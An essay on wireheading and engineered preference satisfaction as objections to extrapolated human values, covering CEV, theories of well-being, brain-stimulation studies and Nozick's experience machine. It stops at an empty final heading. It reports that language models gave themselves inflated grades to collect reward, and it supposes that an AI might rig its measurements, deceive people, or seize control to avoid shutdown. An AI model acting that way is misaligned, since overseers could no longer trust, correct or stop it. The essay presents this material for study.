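# Wireheading and engineered preference satisfaction as objections to extrapolated human values

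## Extrapolated volition, value learning and two ways of satisfying a drive

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they had more knowledge, more time to think and the characters they wish they had, and it would act first on the points where those wants agree. It would do this instead of obeying people's present orders or enforcing a moral code chosen by its programmers.

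Such a proposal measures success by human wants, and a powerful AI could satisfy a want in more than one way. It could stimulate a person's brain to produce the feeling of satisfaction without the events that normally cause it, which writers on AI call wireheading. It could also engineer preference satisfaction, either by arranging the world to match people's preferences in every detail or by changing those preferences to match whatever is easiest to supply, which is called preference shaping. Some critics regard these outcomes as disasters that CEV might bring about, while others, especially hedonists, find them less objectionable.

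### A decision and a volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man, Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. His *decision* is box A. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred still wants box B, and argues that someone who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A has not really helped him.

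He puts the complaint in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess about which one that was. If he had known the facts, he would have chosen box B.

With ordinary boxes these amount to the same thing, but they differ once the helper can change Fred. If the helper hands over box A together with a pill that makes empty boxes delightful, Fred feels no disappointment and never regrets his choice. But he still lacks the diamond, and if he had known everything beforehand, he would presumably still have asked for box B. An optimiser can remove reactions such as disappointment and regret, but it cannot change what Fred wanted when he asked.

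Extrapolating Fred's volition in the diamond case takes only one extra fact. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what this Fred would want the code of an AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and would face moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different routes through that education would produce different answers, so something has to define the route. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the *dynamic*. It takes a model of a person's mind, adds what the AI knows, and returns an interpretation of the person's volition. Calling a procedure a dynamic does not guarantee that its output reflects what the person wants, since, as Yudkowsky notes, one could define a dynamic that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

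### The clauses, and how far to trust them

CEV limits the directions in which the dynamic may move a person. Four clauses do most of the work.

- *Knew more.* The dynamic adds true beliefs, as with the location of the diamond.
- *Thought faster.* Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought they would see a simpler way and prefer it. Yudkowsky lets this clause cover thinking better as well as thinking longer.
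- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. A look inside his mind shows that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
- *Had grown up farther together.* People form their values in company, so the dynamic should not model the person each of us would become alone in a padded cell. It includes the social influences that make people kinder and may leave out those that people judge worthless.

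The remaining clauses govern what the AI does with the results. Where humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI keeps the options open. It weighs preferences by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a strong, settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. People's wishes also determine which of their desires the extrapolation includes and how the procedure may rewrite itself.

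The clause about the people we wish we were matters most for wireheading, because it separates a drive (a built-in motivation such as hunger, curiosity or the wish for company) from what a person wants to do about it. If someone would rather be rid of a craving, the AI has no clear reason to satisfy it. But the clause could also support engineered satisfaction, because a wish to be more easily contented is also a wish about what kind of person to be.

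Yudkowsky offers some admittedly ad hoc measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability. For example, the best possible prediction may be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, you would find the volition incomprehensible.

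In his first formulation, all of these limited what the AI may bring about more than what it may prevent. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. That would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but a fair reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

He demoted this rule within the same paper, arguing that CEV is an *initial dynamic*. It is meant to find out what solution humanity wants, which might be a different AI, a constitution, a legislature or an orderly shutdown. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from a picture of a good future, which he calls a "Nice Place to Live". He sketches one, with a small set of background rules that people can learn and that leave the details of individual lives alone. He would not build it into the AI, because such provisions are guesses and are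 hard to remove once in place. He came to see the rule favouring vetoes as another such provision, which might make it too hard to move beyond the programmers' starting point.

Because CEV specifies a procedure rather than a particular future, a critic has to argue that the procedure could lead to a world of engineered contentment, or could fail to recognise what is wrong with such a world. Yudkowsky's safeguards include a rule that programmers must not steer a running CEV and, possibly, a "Last Judge" who could inspect the outcome and refuse it.

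A later restatement on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment, is more cautious about when to attempt CEV. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* advises against CEV for a first attempt and reserves it for builders who are already extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target. The article also says that an AI should not simply predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because by then everyone might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while modifying their own brains.

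Arbital's companion article *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* adds two conditions that bear on preference shaping. First, taking a pill that changes what you think is right does not change what is right, so extrapolation starts from the mind you have before taking it. Second, arguments count only if they meet conditions we would endorse for telling a valid argument from one that merely changes our minds, since even spiral patterns that "hack" a human brain might change minds. These conditions rule out the crudest manipulation, but they depend heavily on a test of valid persuasion that nobody has yet written down, and human judgement has to supply that test as well.

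Writers on alignment still cite CEV, often to disagree with it. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, describes CEV as "volitional all the way down" because its only criterion of correctness is what humanity would want. An AI following CEV would therefore deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity endorses some benevolent deception. The paper proposes minimum constraints, including honesty, that no extrapolated want may override. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner of its own programme but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

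### Value learning

CEV is one of a family of proposals called value learning, in which an AI infers what people value from evidence and acts on the inferred values. Rohin Shah's 2018 essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the boldest version, in which the AI learns a utility function (a scoring of possible outcomes) from human behaviour and then maximises it, doing better for people than they could do for themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning also infers goals from behaviour, though much of that work aims only at imitation. To improve on human performance, an AI needs a theory of human mistakes. If Fred asks for box A, his request doesn't show whether he wants the box itself or wants a diamond and has guessed wrong about where it is. Commenters on the essay objected that people with different experiences end up with different values, so even unlimited observation may not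 reveal one stable utility function. Shah replied that anyone who accepts this has reason to doubt every scheme in which an AI optimises a human utility function. One suggested fix was to ask people now how they would like to work out their values, and to learn the rest only from lives in which they do it that way. The problem is more serious when the AI itself supplies some of the experiences, a possibility that formal models of value learners make precise.

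### What a satisfied drive is worth

Knowing what people want, or would want, is not enough to determine what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows the standard division of theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories, which differ considerably on how good a fully satisfied drive is for a person.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and the absence of suffering make a life go well. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, and John Stuart Mill added quality. A hedonist judges the satisfaction of a drive by how pleasant it is and whether it reduces later pleasure. If someone could feel the pleasure of a meal without eating, a hedonist would object only because that person might starve.

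On the desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled when the world is as the person wants it to be, so someone who wants friends gains nothing from merely feeling befriended. The simplest version counts only present desires, and has difficulty with the case of an angry adolescent who holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger to spite his mother. Other versions look at a whole life, and some of these give priority to desires about its overall shape, so a fully satisfied craving may count for little if the person would rather live without the craving.

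A further refinement counts the desires a person would have with full information. The motivating case is an orphan who has been a monk since childhood and turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what either life is like. An awkward case for the refinement is a brilliant, fully informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is the best life for her.

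The informed-desire theory looks much like extrapolated volition for one person. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if I do not want something now, but would want it if I were informed, giving it to me satisfies no desire I actually have. Anyone who says it benefits me anyway has moved to an objective-list theory and is using hypothetical desires as evidence of what belongs on the list. CEV is a procedure for deciding what to do and does not presuppose a theory of welfare. Still, when extrapolated and actual wants differ, a defender who presents CEV as a way of benefiting people must say either that the thing is good for people who do not want it, or that somebody must first bring them to want it.

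Objective-list theorists hold that well-being includes goods other than pleasure and satisfied desire, such as knowledge, friendship and, for some theorists, autonomy. Pleasure is usually on the list too, so they give a satisfied drive some value even when nothing else comes with it, but they deny that it is enough. Critics call this view elitist because it implies that things can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Hybrid theories answer this objection by counting a listed good only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

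### Four things an optimiser can alter

If an AI scores itself by how satisfied a lonely woman's drive for company is, it can raise the score by changing any of four things.

| What the AI alters | What happens to her | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | An electrode or drug ends the loneliness; she has no more company than before | Wireheading |
| Her beliefs | She thinks she has friends, and there is nobody there | Illusion or deception |
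| The world | People who like her move in nearby and become her friends | Engineered preference satisfaction (world fitted to preferences) |
| Her preferences | She stops wanting company and is content alone | Engineered preference satisfaction (preference shaping) |

The distinction between signal and belief comes from Tomasik (2014), an essay on why animals and AIs do or do not wirehead. Drugs and electrical stimulation imitate the brain's reward signals directly. Other rewards depend on what a creature believes, such as that someone loves it, and are harder to fake because creatures cannot choose their beliefs. An animal chased by a predator cannot convince itself that it is relaxing on the beach. The AI safety researcher Tom Everitt includes preferences as a target in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's 2019 essay *Defining AI wireheading*, which asks whether an agent tampers with its reward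 function, its observations or the preferences of the user who gives it feedback. The remaining target is the world, which ordinary help changes.

In practice the rows overlap. New friends change a person's tastes, but this counts as preference shaping only if someone planned the change to make her wants easier to satisfy. Preferences that are easy to satisfy can also form without anyone planning them. If she had stopped wanting company because none was available, she would have an adaptive preference, which is one formed by adjusting to limited options.

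A hedonist ranks the outcomes in the rows by how pleasant they are and objects to none of them in principle. An objective-list theorist who values friendship finds it only in the row where the AI changed the world. A desire theorist agrees that changing the signal or the woman's beliefs fails her, since she wanted company and still has none. The case where the AI changed her preference is harder to judge, because the AI failed by what she wanted before the change but succeeded completely by what she wants afterwards.

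Tomasik describes the same choice of standards for an AI that is considering whether to rewrite its own code so that it always reports maximum reward. If it judges the rewrite by its current goals, it will refuse, because it expects to stop pursuing them afterwards. If it judges the rewrite by the reward it will then report, it will go ahead. For people, neither standard is obviously right. Judging a change by someone's later preferences makes it easy to succeed by shaping those preferences, while judging by earlier ones counts against much of education and growing up.

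### Wireheading in people and in machines

The meaning of "wireheading" has shifted. LessWrong's *Wireheading*, a community wiki article, defines the core meaning as artificially stimulating the brain for pleasure. It also gives an expanded meaning, which covers any "counterfeit utility" that feels good but fails to realise what we value. The narrow meaning is more useful here because the expanded one assumes that pleasure can be counterfeit, which hedonists reject.

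An AI wireheads when it seizes control of its own reward signal, whether or not it enjoys anything. *What is wireheading*, a short explainer, distinguishes this from an AI making humans feel good while leaving out much of what makes life worth living, and notes that some pure hedonists would see nothing missing. *Defining AI wireheading* defines the term by measurement. An agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow channel that was supposed to measure progress towards its intended goal, instead of advancing that goal. Armstrong's example is an AI tasked with raising air pressure. It wireheads if it rigs the world's barometers, but not if it floods the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which is terrible but on the same scale as its goal. Building a small pressurised dome around each barometer would count as wireheading, but the case becomes unclear as the domes grow and merge.

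Language models do this in the laboratory when their training allows it. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. In one condition the grade was the reward, so a model earned more by always giving itself a 1 than by grading imperfect work honestly. On summarisation, reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of roughly 0.20 for models with an outside grader. The models also overrated their summaries when their grades had no effect on reward, but by less. In arithmetic, one model inflated its grades but still got about three-quarters of the sums right.

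Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave simulated agents something closer to a biological drive. The agents' main task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three "needs", each starting at 0.5 and growing over time. The total drive was the sum of the squares of the needs, so it began at 0.75, and the agents earned reward whenever it fell. Over an episode, the rises and falls add up to the starting value minus the final value, so no agent could collect more than 0.75 in relief. Metoyer then added an action that set all three needs to zero. Agents with this action learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

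Easy relief got in the way of learning the task, even though ignoring the task was not the best strategy. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked for each task, some route to the goal earned more than 0.75, so the agents would have done best to press the reset once or twice and still finish the task. They never learned to do this, and their behaviour stayed close to random. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, they learned the task in every run. These details do not support reading the result as satisfied creatures losing interest in the world.

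The human and machine senses of "wireheading" meet when an AI's goal concerns human satisfaction. If its designers want people's lives to go well and measure this by pleasure, the brain's reward system is the narrow channel, and an AI that stimulates it both wireheads the person and games its own goal. But Armstrong remarks that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder", because if the reading itself is what one really wanted, taking over the instrument achieves the goal. A hedonist can therefore use the same definition to reply that stimulating the reward system doesn't game the goal, since pleasure is the goal itself.

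Critics of extrapolated volition draw three objections from this material:

- A state that stimulates or satisfies human drives to the maximum may not be good, even if an extrapolated humanity would choose it.
- An AI may produce satisfaction by engineering the wants themselves, so that satisfied people are no proof that it has served them well.
- People may lose their autonomy when a designer, meaning an agent that deliberately determines what others will value, directs their development, even if they come to endorse the result.

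## Electrodes in the brain's reward system

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in which animals, and later people, could switch on an electric current in their own brains. Textbooks long described the wires as "pleasure electrodes". The original reports show that some rats and patients pressed a button again and again, but researchers still dispute how much pleasure the current gave them.

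### The rats

James Olds and Peter Milner, psychologists at McGill University, found a reward centre by accident. In an account reproduced as HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds recalls that they planned to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), he was giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current in an open field when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst.

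In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. Each press sent a brief pulse to the septal area, near the middle of the brain, and brought no other reward. As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, the rats kept pressing about as fast as animals do for natural rewards, so Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself.

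Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the follow-up experiments and reported how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate different parts of the brain. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more.

| Where the electrode was | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| No current, after the first hour | about 5 or fewer |
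| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

Olds wondered whether the rats pressed the pedal only out of a compulsion that took hold in a small box, so he had hungry rats run a maze with the pedal at the far end. Their average time on the first run of each day, before they had felt any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds on day one to 12 seconds on day four. They were evidently heading for something they remembered. In another test, rats had to cross a floor that shocked their feet to reach the next few pulses. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

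The popular image of a rat pressing a pedal until it collapses fits some electrode sites better than others. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then continued at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours, seemingly because it was satiated.

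The results also counted against the leading theory of reward, which held that a reward is the reduction of a drive, as when food relieves hunger. Olds's rats worked to stimulate their own brains even though they had no obvious deficit to relieve. So an AI that maximized its reward signal would not necessarily satisfy any drive. Metoyer's simulated agents fit the older theory, since they earned reward only when their needs decreased.

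In 1956 Olds wrote of "pleasure centers in the brain". By his final publication, in 1977, he considered it an open question whether the rewarding sites shared anything that could properly be called pleasure.

### Heath's patients

Unlike rats, people can describe what the current feels like. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in patients at Tulane University who were in a poor position to refuse. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes the programme as controversial and its subjects as people institutionalised with epilepsy, schizophrenia, depression and other severe conditions.

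Heath's best-known patient was a young man he called B-19, who had depression and suicidal thoughts and used drugs. Heath also intended the treatment to change B-19's sexual orientation, an aim researchers now recognise as unethical. Berridge and Kringelbach (2011), two neuroscientists who re-examined the old cases, report that B-19 pressed his button more than a thousand times in one session and protested when the staff took it away. Heath wrote that the current gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth", along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate.

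Those are Heath's words, and as Berridge and Kringelbach point out, he never quotes B-19 as saying that the stimulation felt good. It did not bring B-19 to orgasm or replace sex. He wanted more sex while the current was on, and he wanted to press the button again. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, a case report on epilepsy, mentions 54 patients in Heath's wider series whom he aroused by stimulating the septal region, none of whom reached orgasm either.

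In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), a report on two patients, Heath concluded that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

The absence of a quotation is weak evidence that B-19 felt no pleasure, since Heath may have summarised what his patient told him. Other doctors' patients did report good feelings. The review *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes a surgeon named Schvarcz who stimulated the septal area in 19 people with chronic pain. Twelve had partial relief, and stronger current brought a sense of well-being and relaxation. Relief from severe pain may explain some of these good feelings. Another doctor reported that septal stimulation caused flushing and nausea.

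### A woman who asked others to take the device away

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. They gave her a control to adjust the current's strength herself, and she discovered that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations.

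At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. An ulcer formed on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. She sometimes begged for someone to limit her access, but each time demanded the stimulator back soon afterwards, according to a passage from the case report reproduced in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). Over two years she also developed anxiety attacks, feelings of unreality, bouts of compulsively drinking fluids and almost complete inactivity.

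*Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, a book extract by the science writer Lone Frank published in Nautilus, attributes her behaviour to stimulation that felt so good that she ignored every other discomfort. In the clinical description, however, she reported erotic sensations mixed with anxiety, extreme thirst, and waves of heat and cold during a session at the hospital. She was strongly aroused but did not reach orgasm. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation, but this does not establish how pleasant the compulsion is.

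The electrode changed the signal in her brain, and she controlled the dose herself. She asked for limits but also wanted the control back, a conflict Yudkowsky would call "muddle". His clause about the people we wish we were seems to favour her request for limits. But the device also treated her pain, so an AI that honoured this request by removing it might have left her worse off by her own standards. On reflection, she may have wanted pain relief from a device she could not turn up.

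### A man who asked to be a little happier

A more recent patient, a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, did say that stimulation made him happy. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10. Nautilus reports the results.

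| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. The two men settled on 3 volts, where his happiness and anxiety were both roughly normal. The next day, before going home, he said that he felt fine but would like to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and told him that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall, so that good events can still feel good. The patient gave in. He later stopped coming to his check-ups, and the hospital lost touch with him.

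Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed the case in an ethics paper. They found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier, even healthy people. They objected on practical grounds that nobody had shown it would benefit healthy people, that it could do serious harm, and that it was very expensive. They also argued that a doctor need not exceed the therapeutic range on request, since patients do not choose the settings of their pacemakers. Frank replies that few people understand heart rhythms, whereas everyone is an expert on their own mood.

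These are one man's ratings, given to the doctor controlling the voltage. Still, his request is better evidence of what he valued than B-19's thousand presses. He had tried the higher settings, he made the request a day later at the ordinary setting, and he asked for a modest increase when he could have asked for the maximum. But he did not know how weeks at a higher voltage would affect him. Extrapolating his volition would mean supplying that knowledge, which his doctors also lacked.

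### Wanting without liking

Berridge has argued for decades that reward has separable parts. He uses 'liking' for the brain's pleasure reaction and 'wanting', or incentive salience, for the process that makes a thing, or a cue for it, attractive and urgent to pursue. The quotation marks show that either process can happen without a conscious feeling. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) also separates 'wanting' from ordinary desire for a goal that a person thinks about and endorses. These processes usually work together, but an addict can 'want' a drug intensely while desiring to be free of it.

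Researchers measure 'liking' in an animal by watching its face. Rats, apes and human babies stick out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein switched on electrodes in the hypothalamus of rats, which made the rats eat at least four times as much as normal. The rats showed no more 'liking' for sugar than before, and sometimes gaped as if it were bitter, which suggests that the current had not made food more delicious.

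Dopamine experiments support the same conclusion. Many self-stimulation electrodes trigger the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger that scientists once thought produced pleasure. Rats that have lost about 99% of the relevant dopamine neurons still react normally to sweetness, and patients with Parkinson's disease, who are also short of dopamine, give sweet tastes normal ratings. Raising dopamine makes animals work harder for sugar without increasing their 'liking' for it. By contrast, opioid drugs injected into certain "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat, roughly double the 'liking' reactions.

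People, too, can pursue a reward without getting much pleasure from it. Berridge cites an experiment in which cocaine users worked for infusions of the drug, and chose them over salt water, at doses too low to feel. Some Parkinson's patients on high doses of drugs that mimic dopamine start to gamble or shop compulsively, usually without reporting intense pleasure.

Berridge and Kringelbach therefore propose that most of the famous electrodes produced 'wanting' with little 'liking', with each pulse making the next one more attractive. They also describe a woman with an electrode in another region, the subthalamic nucleus. She declared herself in love with two neurologists and went on clothes-buying binges, but she also grew tense and hostile and came to believe that her sons were plotting to take her money. A man stimulated in the same region laughed and at first found it funny, then asked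 the doctors to stop making him laugh.

The evidence for this reading is strong in rats but only moderate in people. A rat's facial reactions show how much it likes the sugar, but the current could produce a separate pleasure that doesn't show on its face. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may have caused real pleasure and that future ones might. Results also vary among patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. In 2008 Schlaepfer and his colleagues described patients who usually could not tell whether the current was on and felt no pleasure from it, though one suddenly planned a visit to Cologne Cathedral and another wished to take up bowling again. But Synofzik's patient, stimulated in the same structure, gave his well-being the highest possible score. The exact placement of the electrodes might explain the difference, since the accumbens hotspot in rats fills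 only about a tenth of the structure.

The distinction creates a practical problem for value learning. An AI that inferred values from behaviour alone might conclude that the woman with the thalamic electrode valued stimulation more than her family, because she chose it over them nearly every hour of the day. Her pleas for someone to restrict it are evidence against that conclusion, and her reports of anxiety suggest that she was not getting much pleasure from it. Counting lever presses measures 'wanting', so to learn what she valued, the AI would also need to know what she felt and what she thought of her own behaviour.

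The distinction also weakens these cases as objections to hedonism. A life of craving with little pleasure is bad by a hedonist's own standard, so the woman's decline is not a counterexample. To test whether pleasure is enough for a good life, one has to imagine a technology that reliably delivers it, as Robert Nozick did with his experience machine.

### An attraction that need not take over

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks an AI that learns and plans in roughly the way a human brain does is unlikely to devote itself to seizing its own reward signal, even if it discovers that signal. He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is a wish for more reward *other things equal*, from a strong one, which is a willingness to do anything to get it. Most people have the weak kind, since they like to feel good but also care about other things.

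He argues that such an agent can only want things it has concepts for, such as football, cake or its own reward. A learning process he calls credit assignment attaches value to those concepts. Roughly, when something good happens, whatever the agent is thinking about at that moment gets the credit. When the agent later considers a plan, it judges the plan by the values its concepts have acquired, rather than simply calculating how much reward would follow.

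An agent that understands reward will probably come to see it as good, so some attraction to wireheading is hard to prevent. But if the agent's learning process has ever attached value to anything else, the agent has a reason to care about something besides reward. Byrnes uses himself as an example. He knows cocaine would produce intense feelings, but the thought of taking it doesn't appeal to him, because reading about a drug doesn't train the brain's values the way taking it does.

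In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) explains that he avoids methamphetamine because it would stop him from valuing his health and his wife. He judges the drug by his current goals, as Tomasik's AI could judge a rewrite of its own code. He argues that an AI would likewise refuse to deceive itself if it scored the state of the world represented in its model instead of a reward signal, because it would need that model to be accurate.

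Both arguments explain why someone might refuse the first dose better than they explain what happens after it. In Byrnes's account, direct experience retrains the agent's values, and he warns that an agent whose values came to match the reward signal perfectly would wirehead. An agent can also keep its other values but rarely act on them. The woman with the thalamic electrode cared enough about the rest of her life to ask for help, but she still spent whole days at the dial. Having other values rules out a strong drive in Byrnes's sense, but it does not guarantee that they will outweigh the desire for stimulation.

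Even a weak drive to wirehead can be dangerous in a capable AI. Byrnes points out that an AI planning to wirehead might foresee that people would switch it off and repair it, and might first seize control of its surroundings to stop them.

### Raising mood while keeping it responsive

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, accepts much of the case against wireheading but still supports engineering people to be happier. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* and later essays, he favors what he calls gradients of bliss over uniform bliss. He proposes raising people's baseline mood, perhaps through genetic engineering, so that even their bad days feel better than good days do now. Their moods would still rise and fall with events, and they could keep their projects, relationships and most of their preferences.

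Suppose the lonely woman from the earlier example rates a day with friends 5 and a day alone −3. Adding 20 to every day gives 25 and 17. The gap is still 8, so her feelings give her as much reason to prefer company as before. Wireheading would instead set both days to 30, and her feelings would no longer give her any reason to prefer one to the other. Synofzik had a similar worry about his patient, who had already reached the top of the scale at 4 volts, so a good day could not have felt any better.

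The treatment of depression offers some evidence that stimulation can lift mood without producing a craving. The neurologist Helen Mayberg stimulates a small area of the cortex in people with severe depression. Her first patient described a sudden calm, like noticing the first shoots of spring, which vanished when the current stopped. According to Nautilus, the lasting improvement in such patients comes gradually and has nothing to do with euphoria. Mayberg says the treatment brings them from minus 10 to 0, and the rest is up to them. She doubts that stimulating the reward system itself would work as well, and expects that patients would demand more and more current. Schlaepfer, who does stimulate it, replies that he has never seen mania in those patients. But treating depression does not show what would happen to healthy people whose mood was raised far above 0.

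Pearce's proposal answers the complaint that wireheading cuts people off from their surroundings, provided that good days still feel better than bad ones. In practice, they might not. People often act because a situation has become unbearable, and a woman who feels wonderful alone may never look for friends, even if she would feel better still with them. A critic may also think that some events deserve sorrow. On the raised scale, a bereavement would still be a low point but would feel pleasant, and someone who values grief as part of love would count that as a loss.

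In the example, uniform bliss scores 30 every day and Pearce's gradients score 25 at best, so a hedonist has to prefer wireheading unless it has drawbacks elsewhere. Pearce can reply that people in uniform bliss would have little motive to look after themselves or raise children, but that reply would lose much of its force if an AI could take over those tasks. Desire theorists have a firmer reason to prefer gradients, because a person whose mood rises while her other desires stay the same can still get what she wants from the world.

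Whether her other wants would stay the same is partly an empirical question. Electrodes intended to treat depression or Parkinson's disease have given people new interests in cathedrals, bowling and clothes. A visit to a cathedral seems harmless, and the patient may have been glad of it, but nobody had meant to change what he wanted.

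## The experience machine

The best-known argument that pleasure is not enough for a good life comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it would seem that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose your experiences from a large library and come out briefly every two years to choose more. While inside, you would not know you were in a tank. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

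In a second version, from 1989, Nozick removed some distractions. Users no longer take breaks from the machine, trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide it, and a random device can keep life uncertain. He also asked more exactly whether a life in the machine would be at least as good as any other, since almost anyone might prefer the machine to a life of torture. If nothing counts except how a life feels to the person living it, the answer must be yes.

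### Nozick's reasons for refusing

Nozick gives three reasons not to plug into the machine. He thinks people want to do things, not just to experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, neither kind nor cruel, and Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". His last reason is that the machine confines people to a human-made reality, while many people want to stay open to something deeper.

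Nozick then imagines machines that would fix these faults. A transformation machine would turn you into the sort of person you would like to be. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were makes much the same change to the model of a person. Nozick is sure that nobody would use the transformation machine and then plug into the experience machine. A result machine would produce in the real world any result you would have produced yourself. It involves no illusion, but he still finds it disturbing because it would live people's lives for them.

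The 1989 version adds an example that involves no technology. Parents would not want their child to have a happy life based on deception, where critics only pretended to admire the child's art and a seemingly faithful partner had secret affairs. The child would enjoy being loved because the child believed the love was real.

Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion in a 2007 essay, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and told him they would be so much fun that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. He values the joy, but thinks a discovery has its full value only if someone really makes it and enjoys it. He judges the pill by what he wants before taking it, as Hibbard does with methamphetamine.

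### How the machine differs from an electrode

The electrodes in the Tulane and Tübingen patients changed how they felt but did not change most of their beliefs. B-19 knew that he was in a hospital pressing a button. Nozick's machine produces pleasure through experiences that seem to involve friends, work and danger, so a life inside it can be as varied as a real one. Nozick also stipulates that people enjoy the machine, which rules out their wanting the stimulation without liking it.

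A lonely woman in the machine could have dinner every week with imaginary friends who tease her and remember her birthday. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the catch is that she loses any chance to satisfy her desires in the real world. The machine changes her beliefs, and she chose that change.

This makes the machine a harder test for hedonism than the electrode, since a hedonist cannot object to it on grounds of craving or monotony. The machine also seems to favour the desire-satisfaction theory, because the woman's wish for friends goes unmet. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that a minority of people want to plug in. If they want only certain experiences, the desire theory implies that the machine gives them a better life, which most people would find hard to accept. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reads Nozick as rejecting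 desire theories along with hedonism, and Nozick does say that contact with reality matters whether or not we want it.

*Contact with reality*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that people in a machine can have more or less contact with reality, depending, for instance, on whether the simulation contains other conscious people. Nozick finds a tank in which everyone shares the same illusion less objectionable, but still objectionable.

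### The argument, premise by premise

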